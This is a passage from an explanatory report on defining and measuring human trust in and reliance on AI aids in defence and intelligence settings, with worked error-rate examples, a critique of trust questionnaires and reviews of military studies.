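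Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the scale on two systems. One is ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which answers nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out seismic phases in sensor recordings from Italy, the first step in identifying a seismic event.

| Dimension | ChatGPT, nuclear science questions | PhaseNet, seismic phases |
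|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT had been tested on general science benchmarks, but almost the only public test of nuclear science had just 100 questions. ChatGPT received level 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private, even though it can offer explanations of its answers. PhaseNet's weights were open to inspection. Its developers had measured some of its biases, but it stayed at level 1 for robustness because they had not measured that.

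The performance levels rate how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is. PhaseNet reaches level 3 even though it finds only about 80 per cent of the phases it should, give or take 5 percentage points, because its developers measured this on the right task and estimated the uncertainty. An image aid that performs badly could reach level 4 if its testers documented its failures thoroughly enough.

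Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. They scored both systems themselves and do not report testing whether seeing the levels helps users calibrate their trust. The scale still seems useful for setting minimum requirements. An office that lets analysts skip images might require level 3 for bias and robustness, because that level requires telling users when not to use the system. The office would still need a separate limit on errors.

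### When an analyst may dismiss an image unseen

The hypothetical image aid shows how to set such a limit. So far it has only sorted the analyst's queue. Her office wants a new version to mark images with no missile launcher as empty, so she can dismiss them without looking.

She takes 2 minutes to review an image and, to keep the example simple, always finds a launcher if there is one. Her commander judges that missing a launcher does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes of her time. If *p* is the chance that an image marked empty holds a launcher, dismissing it without review does as much harm, on average, as losing 1,000 × *p* minutes. Reviewing it takes 2 minutes, so she is justified in dismissing it only if *p* is below 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 per cent.

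The aid's sensitivity, the share of images with launchers that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its specificity, the share of empty images that it correctly marks as empty, is 95 per cent. Neither figure is the chance the analyst needs, which also depends on how many of the images hold a launcher. If *L* is that share:

*p* = *L* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (*L* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *L*) × specificity)

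When 1 per cent of images hold a launcher, *p* is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9405), or about 0.11 per cent, and she may dismiss images marked empty. When 5 per cent do, *p* rises to 0.55 per cent, and she should open every image marked empty.

Decoys could also make it a mistake to dismiss images the aid marks empty. Suppose an enemy's decoys set off so many false alarms that someone raises the aid's alert threshold. False alarms return to their old level, but the aid now detects only 60 per cent of real launchers. At the 1 per cent rate, the chance of a launcher in an image marked empty rises to 0.42 per cent.

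The table works through 10,000 images in each case.

| | 1% hold a launcher | 5% hold a launcher | 1% hold a launcher, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images marked empty | 9,415 | 9,075 | 9,445 |
| Launchers among them | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of a launcher in an image marked empty | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.42% |
| Review time saved, in minutes | 18,830 | 18,150 | 18,890 |
| Cost of misses, in minutes | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
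| Net result, in minutes | 8,830 gained | 31,850 lost | 21,110 lost |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 94.75% | 94.65% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes across the three cases, although dismissal is worthwhile in only one of them. The aid would meet a contract requirement of 94 per cent accuracy every time. At the 1 per cent rate, a program that marked every image empty would also meet it, with 99 per cent accuracy, while finding nothing.

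If everything else stays the same, dismissal stops being worthwhile once about 1.9 per cent of images hold a launcher, or once sensitivity drops below about 81 per cent. The analyst can't easily detect either change from the images she dismisses. The flagged images, which she does open, give some warning if launchers become more common, because she would find 450 in every 10,000 images instead of 90. But with decoys she would find only 60, which she could mistake for a drop in the number of launchers. The office therefore also has to open a random sample of the images marked empty.

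The share of images with a launcher also depends on what counts as an image. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) builds on an earlier search of about 90,000 square kilometres of coastal China with 16 known missile sites. Software cut the area that people had to examine by a factor of 660. They then checked some 2,100 candidate locations in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a traditional visual search. Even if the candidates included every known site, fewer than one in a hundred was a known site. The later study fed its software squares about 300 metres across. Covering the whole area would take roughly a million squares, so the rate for squares would be about 16 in a million. An office that applied the candidate rate to squares would greatly overestimate the share with a launcher.

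The figure of 1,000 minutes is a judgement about harm and cannot be determined by testing the aid. At the 1 per cent rate without decoys, dismissal is worthwhile if the harm from a miss is put at less than about 1,880 minutes. A commander who put it at 5,000 minutes would have to forbid dismissal. The assumption that review finds every launcher matters less. If the analyst found only 84 per cent of them, reviewing would be worth less and the limit would rise to about 0.24 per cent.

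### The definition in full

The office could write its definition as follows. The particulars are invented like the rest of the example.

An analyst trusts the aid for this use if she expects that, under the conditions below, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 images it marks empty will contain a launcher. Her trust is warranted if she expects this because of the evidence below. It is calibrated if the error rate she expects rises and falls with the aid's actual error rate.

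| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Trustor | Image analysts on the desert desk who have completed the aid's training course, including practice on images that the aid got wrong |
| System and version | Version 4.2 of the aid, with the alert threshold used in its acceptance test, receiving images from one named satellite sensor |
| Task | Mark an image "empty" if it holds no mobile missile launcher, and flag it otherwise |
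| Act of reliance | Dismissing an image marked "empty" without opening it |
| Operating conditions and exclusions | Open desert in daylight, from the viewing angles in the test, when no more than 1% of images hold a launcher. Analysts open every image that shows a town, tree cover, snow or heavy cloud, and every image that the aid can't read |
| Adversary | An enemy that hides launchers under the kinds of camouflage in the test. The definition assumes that the enemy uses no decoys and can't alter the images or the aid's training data |
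| Cost of each error | A needless review costs 2 minutes. A missed launcher costs the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, a figure set by the commander. The chance of a launcher in an image marked "empty" must therefore stay below 0.2% |
| Evidence required | A test by people independent of the developer, on images of this region that the developer has not seen, showing with a stated level of confidence that the chance is below 0.2%. Separate results for each viewing angle and type of camouflage. A trial with analysts on normal shifts. The analysts receive a summary of the results |
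| End of validity | Six months after the test, or sooner if anyone changes the version, alert threshold or sensor, if intelligence reports decoys, if the estimated share of images with launchers exceeds 1%, or if random checks suggest that the chance has reached 0.2%. Analysts then open every image until the authorising official renews the definition |

The definition sets the limit at 1 per cent, even though dismissal would remain worthwhile up to about 1.9 per cent, because the office can only estimate how many launchers there are. The confidence level stated in the evidence entry determines how many test images the office needs.

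Using Tate's three criteria, the office can now turn the entries into claims for the official who authorises the aid:

- In the stated conditions, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the images that the aid marks empty hold a launcher. The independent test would supply the evidence.
- The aid does not mark an image empty when it can't read it. Testers could check this by feeding it damaged files.
- Analysts dismiss only images that the definition allows them to dismiss, and they go back to opening everything when it expires. The shift trial and the aid's logs would show whether they do.

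The last claim might be the hardest to support. An analyst can't tell that an image shows snow if she never opens it. The office would need to identify excluded images some other way, such as with weather data or a map of towns, and put them in a separate queue before the aid marks anything.

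## Measuring trust and reliance

Under the office's definition, an analyst trusts the image aid if she expects fewer than 2 in every 1,000 images it marks empty to contain a launcher. The most direct way to measure her trust is to ask her how many she expects. A tester can then compare her answer with the aid's actual error rate, which was about 1 in 1,000 in the worked example. If she says 1, she trusts the aid and her estimate is about right, but if she says 10, she doesn't trust it and overestimates its error rate.

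This question fits the definition exactly, but an analyst who has never thought in errors per thousand may guess. The answer also can't be used to compare the aid with a chat assistant. Most researchers use general questionnaires instead. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use such questionnaires.

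The office defines trust as an attitude, so a questionnaire is a suitable way to measure it. A definition based on willingness to be vulnerable would require different questions, and one based on reliance would require a record of behaviour.

### The Jian scale

Razin and Alexander divide trust questionnaires into those with one factor and those with several. A factor is a group of questions that people tend to answer alike, which suggests that the questions measure the same thing. One-factor questionnaires produce a single score that can show whether someone trusts a system, and those with several factors can help explain why. Razin and Alexander recommend short questionnaires during a task and longer ones before it, after it or between missions. Too many questions tire people and make their answers worse.

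The most widely used questionnaire is from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are positive, such as that the system is dependable or that the user has confidence in it, and five are negative, such as that the system is deceptive. In the original research, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Jian and colleagues therefore treated them as two ends of one scale, and many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all 12.

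Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this works for AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 1,500 people online and kept usable responses from 1,485 adults in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly. In the videos of bad performance, the car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot made mistakes such as saying that the sky is brown. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

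Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, and 4.1 for the good car and 2.1 for the bad one. So the scale can distinguish a good system from a terrible one, but it might not detect a fall in an image aid's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent, which is closer to what a defence tester needs to know.

The answers fitted a single factor poorly. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better, and their correlation was only −0.70. Even so, one standard measure of misfit was 0.103, above the target of less than 0.06 that Scharowski and colleagues had set. They advise testers to average the trust and distrust statements separately and never to combine them. The US Army's research laboratory (ARL, 2024) also reports that separate scores can add insight into human-machine teams.

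Two people can get nearly the same combined score for different reasons. In an invented example, a newcomer who has no opinion of the aid rates every statement 2. An experienced analyst who trusts the aid over desert but distrusts it over forest rates the positive statements 5 and the negative ones 6. Reversing the negative ratings gives an average of 3.7 for the newcomer and 3.8 for the analyst. The newcomer needs practice with the aid, while the tester should ask the analyst about each terrain separately.

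The second factor may still come from the wording, because all five distrust statements are negative and people sometimes misread or ignore negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. They also found that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, which is some evidence that the two are not simply opposites.

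*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the same scale in two studies of 270 Americans each. Participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. In one study the application performed well or badly, and in the other it acted with high or low integrity. Trust scores differed as expected for every application. Like the other research team, McGrath and colleagues found two factors in the study of performance, but they disagreed with that team about scoring and averaged all 12 ratings into one score.

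Trust scores also predicted whether participants said they would follow the system's recommendations. In the first study, a statistical model that included trust explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions. But participants answered both sets of questions after reading about an imaginary system, so they may just have been keeping their answers consistent, and nobody observed whether they would follow the recommendations. McGrath and colleagues also developed a version with three statements, which gave similar results in two further studies and would be more practical for repeated use during a shift.

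### Changing the wording to fit the context

The definition concerns one aid and one task, so a tester will be tempted to reword the survey's statements to fit. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering a validated survey can easily make it invalid. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, and say that researchers rarely check the altered version.

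Another option is a questionnaire designed for one setting. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* describes one that asks about trust in a particular driving situation. The scale's first validation study found that situational trust was separable from general trust in automation, and that scores differed between videos with and without a near failure. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, however, situational trust correlated strongly (0.85) with the trust score from the Jian scale.

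For the image aid, the office could use an established questionnaire with as few changes as possible and add its own question about errors per thousand. The questionnaire would allow comparisons with other systems, and the added question would test the definition.

### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. People rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about whether they understand the system, including what it should do and what its limits are. Five are about performance, including whether the system behaves consistently and helps them achieve their goals, and whether they feel comfortable relying on its information. In separate studies of military-affiliated people and civilians, Wojton and colleagues found that the answers grouped into these two factors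 and predicted scores on related measures.

The two factors need separate scores here too, because someone can understand a bad system very well. An analyst who rates every statement about understanding 7 and every statement about performance 2 has an overall average of 4.2, just above the midpoint. A reader could mistake that average for moderate trust in an aid she knows is poor.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, April 2022) recommended the test for any person using any system, including to predict when operators would rely on a system too much or too little. In July, Porter and Fealing published an experiment that gave less reason for confidence. They asked 294 people recruited online to sort bullets from empty casings with help from a program called Helper, which was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Some participants read an explanation of how Helper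 worked, while others read a text of similar length that did not explain it.

In the first part, participants could let each of Helper's decisions stand or press a key to sort the object themselves. In the second, they had to choose who would sort the next four objects, and each mistake carried a penalty of between 1 and 100 points. The share who chose to sort by hand rose from 56 per cent at the lowest penalty to 66 per cent at the highest. Participants completed TOAST at the start, between the two parts and at the end.

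TOAST scores fell after the first part among people with the worse Helper but not among those with the better one, so the test responded to performance. But Porter and Fealing found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between final scores and their measure of reliance, which was how sharply each participant shifted towards manual sorting as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never used it would both show no shift, so the result doesn't rule out a link between TOAST scores and the amount of reliance. Still, the experiment provides no support for using TOAST to predict misuse.

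### Measuring what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is how often someone follows the system's advice. This can be misleading because people and systems would often agree without it. Suppose an analyst and an aid each classify 90 per cent of images correctly as "launcher" or "empty", and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82 per cent of images even if she never sees its output. A clearer measure of the aid's influence comes from recording her answer before and after she sees the advice, then calculating how often she switches to the aid's answer when her first answer differed from it.

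Testers can also count how often an operator checks the output, for example by opening images marked empty. They should leave out checks that her office requires, since those don't reflect her own judgement. Switching the system off is a clearer sign that she refuses to rely on it, but it may be rare, and some operators don't have permission to do it.

For a system that acts unless someone stops it, the time an operator takes to intervene is important. The tester measures the time from when the first sign of an error appears on the operator's screen to when the operator overrides the system. A long delay could mean that the operator trusted the system, but she might also have been busy or unable to find the control. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director may not have known that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, and timing his response would not have revealed this.

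Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures, because surveys capture only what people are consciously aware of. They describe measuring trust from physiology as an active area of research. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, note that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. An analyst's pulse might rise because she doubts the aid, or because she has just found a launcher. A tester could use physiological data to choose when to ask her what happened, but shouldn't rely on them to decide whether she trusts the aid.

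### Reliance when it is justified and when it is not

Counting how often people rely on a system does not show whether they rely on it at the right times. For that, a tester needs two rates:

- Justified-reliance rate = times she relied on the system when this was justified ÷ all the times when relying on it was justified
- Unjustified-reliance rate = times she relied on the system when this was not justified ÷ all the times when relying on it was not justified

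Suppose each analyst in a trial receives 1,000 images that the aid has marked empty. The office's definition allows her to dismiss 600 of them unopened. The other 400 arrive after an intelligence report of decoys, so she should open every one.

| Analyst | Dismissed when justified | Dismissed when not justified | Difference | Dismissed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 570 of 600 (95%) | 380 of 400 (95%) | 0 points | 95% |
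| B | 540 of 600 (90%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 points | 58% |
| C | 348 of 600 (58%) | 232 of 400 (58%) | 0 points | 58% |
| D | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0 of 400 (0%) | 10 points | 6% |

A ranks first on justified reliance alone, but she dismisses nearly everything whatever the conditions. D ranks first on unjustified reliance alone, but she hardly uses the aid. B ranks first on the difference between the two rates, and B's behaviour changes when the aid becomes less trustworthy. B and C dismiss the same number of images overall, so an evaluator couldn't distinguish them using a usage log.

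The difference still doesn't account for the harm errors cause. An analyst with rates of 80 and 0 per cent would have the same 80-point difference as B. With the earlier example's review time, harm from a miss, and error rates with and without decoys, B's dismissals would save the equivalent of about 417 minutes and the other analyst's about 450. A tester should report both rates as well as the difference.

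The tester also has to decide in advance what "justified" means. Even when the definition allows an analyst to dismiss images the aid marks empty, about 1 in 1,000 of those images will contain a launcher. Dismissing one of them is a reasonable decision with a bad outcome, so the tester should judge the analyst by the information she had. Judging her by whether the aid was right makes more sense when the images contain clues to the aid's mistakes and the tester wants to learn whether she can spot them.

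A large difference between the rates shows that her reliance is appropriate, but not necessarily that her trust is calibrated. She might open every image after a decoy report because the rules require it, without having any opinion of the aid.

### Why a decision does not reveal its cause

Stracuzzi and Speed distinguish subjective trust, which a person reports, from objective trust, which a tester measures by comparing the person's decisions with the system's recommendations. They say the two often diverge. Someone who says she distrusts a system may still let it influence her decisions.

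A person's decisions are also hard to interpret. As in the example of the doctor and the COVID-19 test, someone who doesn't make the best decision may have misjudged the system, misjudged other evidence or reasoned badly.

Suppose an analyst opens an image marked empty when she should have dismissed it. The aid finds 90 per cent of launchers, 1 per cent of images contain one, and the chance of a launcher in this image is about 0.11 per cent, below the limit of 0.2 per cent. Any of these mistakes could explain what she did:

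| Her mistake | What she believes | Chance of a launcher in this image, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| She misjudges the aid | It finds only 60% of launchers | 0.42% |
| She misjudges other evidence | 5% of images contain a launcher | 0.55% |
| She reasons badly | The aid misses 10% of launchers, so this image has a 10% chance of containing one | 10% |

In every case, she opens the image and expects too many errors to trust the aid under the office's definition. But she is wrong about how well the aid detects launchers only in the first case. Test results for the aid could correct that mistake, while the others call for better intelligence about launcher numbers or training in probability. She might also have all the probabilities right and open the image because she considers a miss more serious than her commander does.

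Mistakes can also cancel out. If she believes that the aid finds 99 per cent of launchers and that 5 per cent of images contain one, she will put the chance that this image contains one at about 0.06 per cent. She will correctly dismiss the image even though both beliefs are wrong.

### Separating some of the causes

One approach is to ask for the beliefs separately. The tester could ask how many of 100 launchers the aid would find, how many of 100 empty images it would wrongly flag, how many of 10,000 images contain a launcher, and how likely this image is to contain one. The first three answers imply a value for the last. If the analyst gives a very different value, her reasoning is probably at fault. The weakness is that she may never have had these numbers in mind until someone asked.

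Recording an analyst's judgement before she sees the aid's output separates her own reading of the image from the aid's influence, but it can also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to commit to their own judgement first. A trial that uses this method may therefore underestimate over-reliance in normal work, where analysts see the aid's answer immediately.

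Testers can also change one thing at a time. They could give comparable groups of analysts the same images and information about launcher numbers, but different versions of the aid. Any reliable difference in behaviour would then come from the aid. Porter and Fealing varied Helper's accuracy and the explanation separately, but 120 people left their experiment early, 63 per cent of them from the groups that received an explanation. The people who stayed may have differed from those who left, which makes the effect of the explanation harder to judge.

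### What two 2026 studies could distinguish

Ventura and colleagues studied whether telling people about a model's limitations helps them calibrate their trust. They recruited 418 people in Britain to assess an AI system that classifies skin lesions. One group saw no examples of its predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw predictions with high confidence, low confidence or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the prediction.

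Each participant then judged 15 cases, using sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, so Ventura and colleagues combined them. Testers who ask users about both trust and trustworthiness may learn very little from the second question.

This result doesn't show that trust and trustworthiness are the same. Both ratings were opinions, and neither measured how good the system was. Participants also never had to act on a prediction, so the study didn't test cases like an overloaded analyst who considers an aid untrustworthy but still accepts being vulnerable to its mistakes.

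Learning about the limitations, compared with seeing no examples, affected the case-by-case ratings in half of the analyses of trust calibration. A 30-item questionnaire about the whole system showed no such difference once Ventura and colleagues accounted for participants' earlier attitudes and knowledge. Ratings of individual outputs may therefore be more sensitive than a long general questionnaire for testing whether a warning changes trust. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

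Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 6 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, but on average 31 per cent of the variation in these distances. Ventura and colleagues took this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. But the system's performance itself varied between the sets, so the distances would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. A rating of 70 on a trust slider also may not correspond to 70 per cent accuracy. Asking participants what error rate they expect would avoid this second problem.

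Ding and colleagues tried to measure trust calibration while people worked. Fifteen participants used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. At each step, software estimated the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the gap between them. A gap beyond a small threshold counted as over-trust or under-trust.

All 15 sessions began in under-trust because of how the researchers chose the starting values. They set the system's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. The initial estimates of human trust came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Nobody had used the chatbot yet, and the benchmark did not measure how well the chatbot would do the tasks.

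Later updates to the estimate of human trust gave about 85 per cent of the weight to whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answer and the rest to her ratings. The result therefore mostly measured reliance, and an overloaded user who accepted answers she doubted could appear to trust the system. The trustworthiness estimate depended on a hidden observer who recorded faults and judged their severity. In 16 of 25 cases where the system got worse, the estimate of human trust did not change. The participants may not have noticed the faults, or may have noticed them and not cared.

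Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shows that two estimates disagree, but not which one is wrong. For example, some participants wrote faulty prompts, and the software counted the resulting poor answers against the chatbot. Ding and colleagues suggest tasks in which people choose between options whose quality the researchers already know. If someone chooses the worse option, the researchers can attribute the error to that person. An intelligence office could build such a task from old images whose contents it has since confirmed, though these might leave out the best-hidden launchers because nobody ever found them.

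## What defence studies found when they measured trust

Few researchers have measured trust among people who do military or intelligence work, and they did not all measure the same thing. Some asked officers to rate imaginary weapons. Others recorded whether cadets accepted advice about aircraft, or tracked pilots' eyes while software appeared to fly their jets. To compare the results, readers need to know what each team counted as trust and whom it tested.

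### Advice about enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each plane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

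Horowitz and Kahn treated trust as a general attitude to AI and measured it with seven statements, such as that AI is exciting or that it is dangerous. They measured reliance by how often people switched answers. They estimate that, after AI advice, the switching rate was 19 per cent among the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among those with more familiarity, and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, a tendency to over-rely on automated advice, among people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident.

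These rates include people who switched to correct a mistake, so the share of switches that were improvements is more informative. This share counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one or from a wrong answer to a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, it was about half for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70 per cent for those who knew the most.

Later evidence suggests that the public differs from the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for these personnel because they saw no reason to expect a difference. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older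 than 25 and had attended university.

Cadets and the public had almost the same average score for general trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). But in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, and trust scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

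The similar averages across seven statements also concealed a difference over whether AI is more accurate than humans, the statement that comes closest to measuring whether people think AI is competent. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem to be shares of all easier trials with AI advice, not just those where the advice was wrong. Cadets completed 1,180 easier trials and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520, which is close to Kahn and colleagues' total of 516. Their statistical model uses only trials with wrong advice and gives rates about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

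The same total casts doubt on Kahn and colleagues' finding about algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is reliable. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But they seem to count anyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice, including people whose first answer already matched it. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier trials, and the AI was right in half of those trials, about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" came from cadets who already agreed with the AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about under-reliance.

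Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets responded to how much testing they were told the adviser had undergone. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. (The paper's text and tables disagree about overall switching, but in both the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to these descriptions as a sign of better calibration. But the advice was right about half the time whatever the description, so cadets were responding to a claim about testing and not to the adviser's accuracy. Trusting such claims is reasonable if they are usually true, but a supplier could exploit that trust.

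It is unclear why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets' training was the reason but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, who got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots were widespread. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but not for country or year. Cadets may also be more reluctant to change their minds, which would protect them from bad advice even if they were no better at judging AI.

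### Following a chatbot despite doubts

The aircraft experiments did not use language models. A small laboratory study, which did not test defence users, shows that people can doubt a chatbot's advice and still follow it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer securely with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. The researchers then switched, without telling the participants, to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as to choose a password of three or four characters.

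Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were more likely to spot bad advice about encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with their intuition or knowledge. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's justification matched what they already believed.

However, the instructions for several tasks told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and participants had no internet access to check it, so some may have followed it because they were told to.

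### What officers include in trust

Surveys of officers have the opposite weakness, since they record opinions about systems that nobody has used. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

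| Feature of the AI technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was about 0.31 lower when the technology killed the most civilians than when it killed two or fewer. Trust varied little with whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or with which other countries had adopted it.

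Lushenko defines trust as a decision, but the officers gave an attitude rating and did not decide whether to use anything. They may also have rated something broader than he intended. He says trust in his sense concerns expected performance, not whether conduct is rightful. But officers gave much lower ratings to technologies that reliably hit their targets and kill hundreds of civilians, though such weapons might be performing exactly as expected. They also rated regulated technologies higher. Their answers fit Razin and Alexander's structural trust, which concerns laws and norms, at least as well as they fit Lushenko's definition.

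It is also unclear which task the officers' trust applies to. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI used in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read only that Army forces had adopted a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he describes what appears to be the same survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another. That may be true, but the survey didn't measure attitudes at each level separately, so it can't show that an officer who trusts a surveillance drone would also trust a program that advises a president.

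The sample was small, with nearly 100 good-quality responses, and Lushenko says it does not represent the US military. In November 2023, he repeated the survey with almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

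West Point cadets, by contrast, looked cautious in the aircraft experiment. The results are compatible, because Lushenko compared cadets with older officers, while Kahn and colleagues compared them with civilians. Cadets might trust AI more than older officers do but less than civilians their age. But the surveys used different questions, so their results can't be used to rank the three groups.

Officers may also approve systems they distrust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) calls this a serious problem. It would be serious if officers approved the systems under pressure from superiors, but less serious if, like the overloaded analyst, they expected to do worse without them.

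### What practitioners say trust means

Interviews can reveal what people have in mind when they answer a question about trust. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten British defence and security practitioners for an hour each, including soldiers, pilots, engineers and a counter-terrorism police official. Most associated trust with reliability and confidence, but they differed over how much control a trusting person gives up. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard sorted their answers into three levels:

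- Absolute trust means handing over control without question. It was more common among people in less senior positions, who tended to work in land forces.
- Interactional trust is conditional, and grows or shrinks with experience of the system. People in technical, security and intelligence roles tended towards this view.
- Self-based trust depends on keeping control and understanding the system well enough to take over. Pilots and others who made their own decisions tended towards it.

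Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, or whether rank, service or job explains them. The levels are also better suited to classifying answers than to classifying people, since one Army major expressed both absolute and self-based trust.

The interviews still point to a problem with surveys, which is that people can give the same rating and mean different things. A soldier and a pilot could both rate their trust in a system 6 out of 7. The soldier might mean that he would let it run without intervening, and the pilot that she knows how to override it. A tester who counted overrides would conclude that the pilot trusted the system less.

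One participant with long Air Force experience said, "I trust something because I'm told to." In Jacovi and Miller's terms, that trust is warranted only if the order depends on how good the system is and not, for example, on a deadline.

Another participant noted that people can distrust a system while acknowledging that it is trustworthy. These people might need practice with the system, or a way to stop it, more than they need better test results.

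### Watching pilots in flight

Highland's *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* describes an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight dogfight scenarios. The pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload.

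These measures agreed with the pilots' own trust ratings well enough for Highland to treat them as possible indicators of trust. But Highland left for future work whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount, which eye-tracking data alone can't show.

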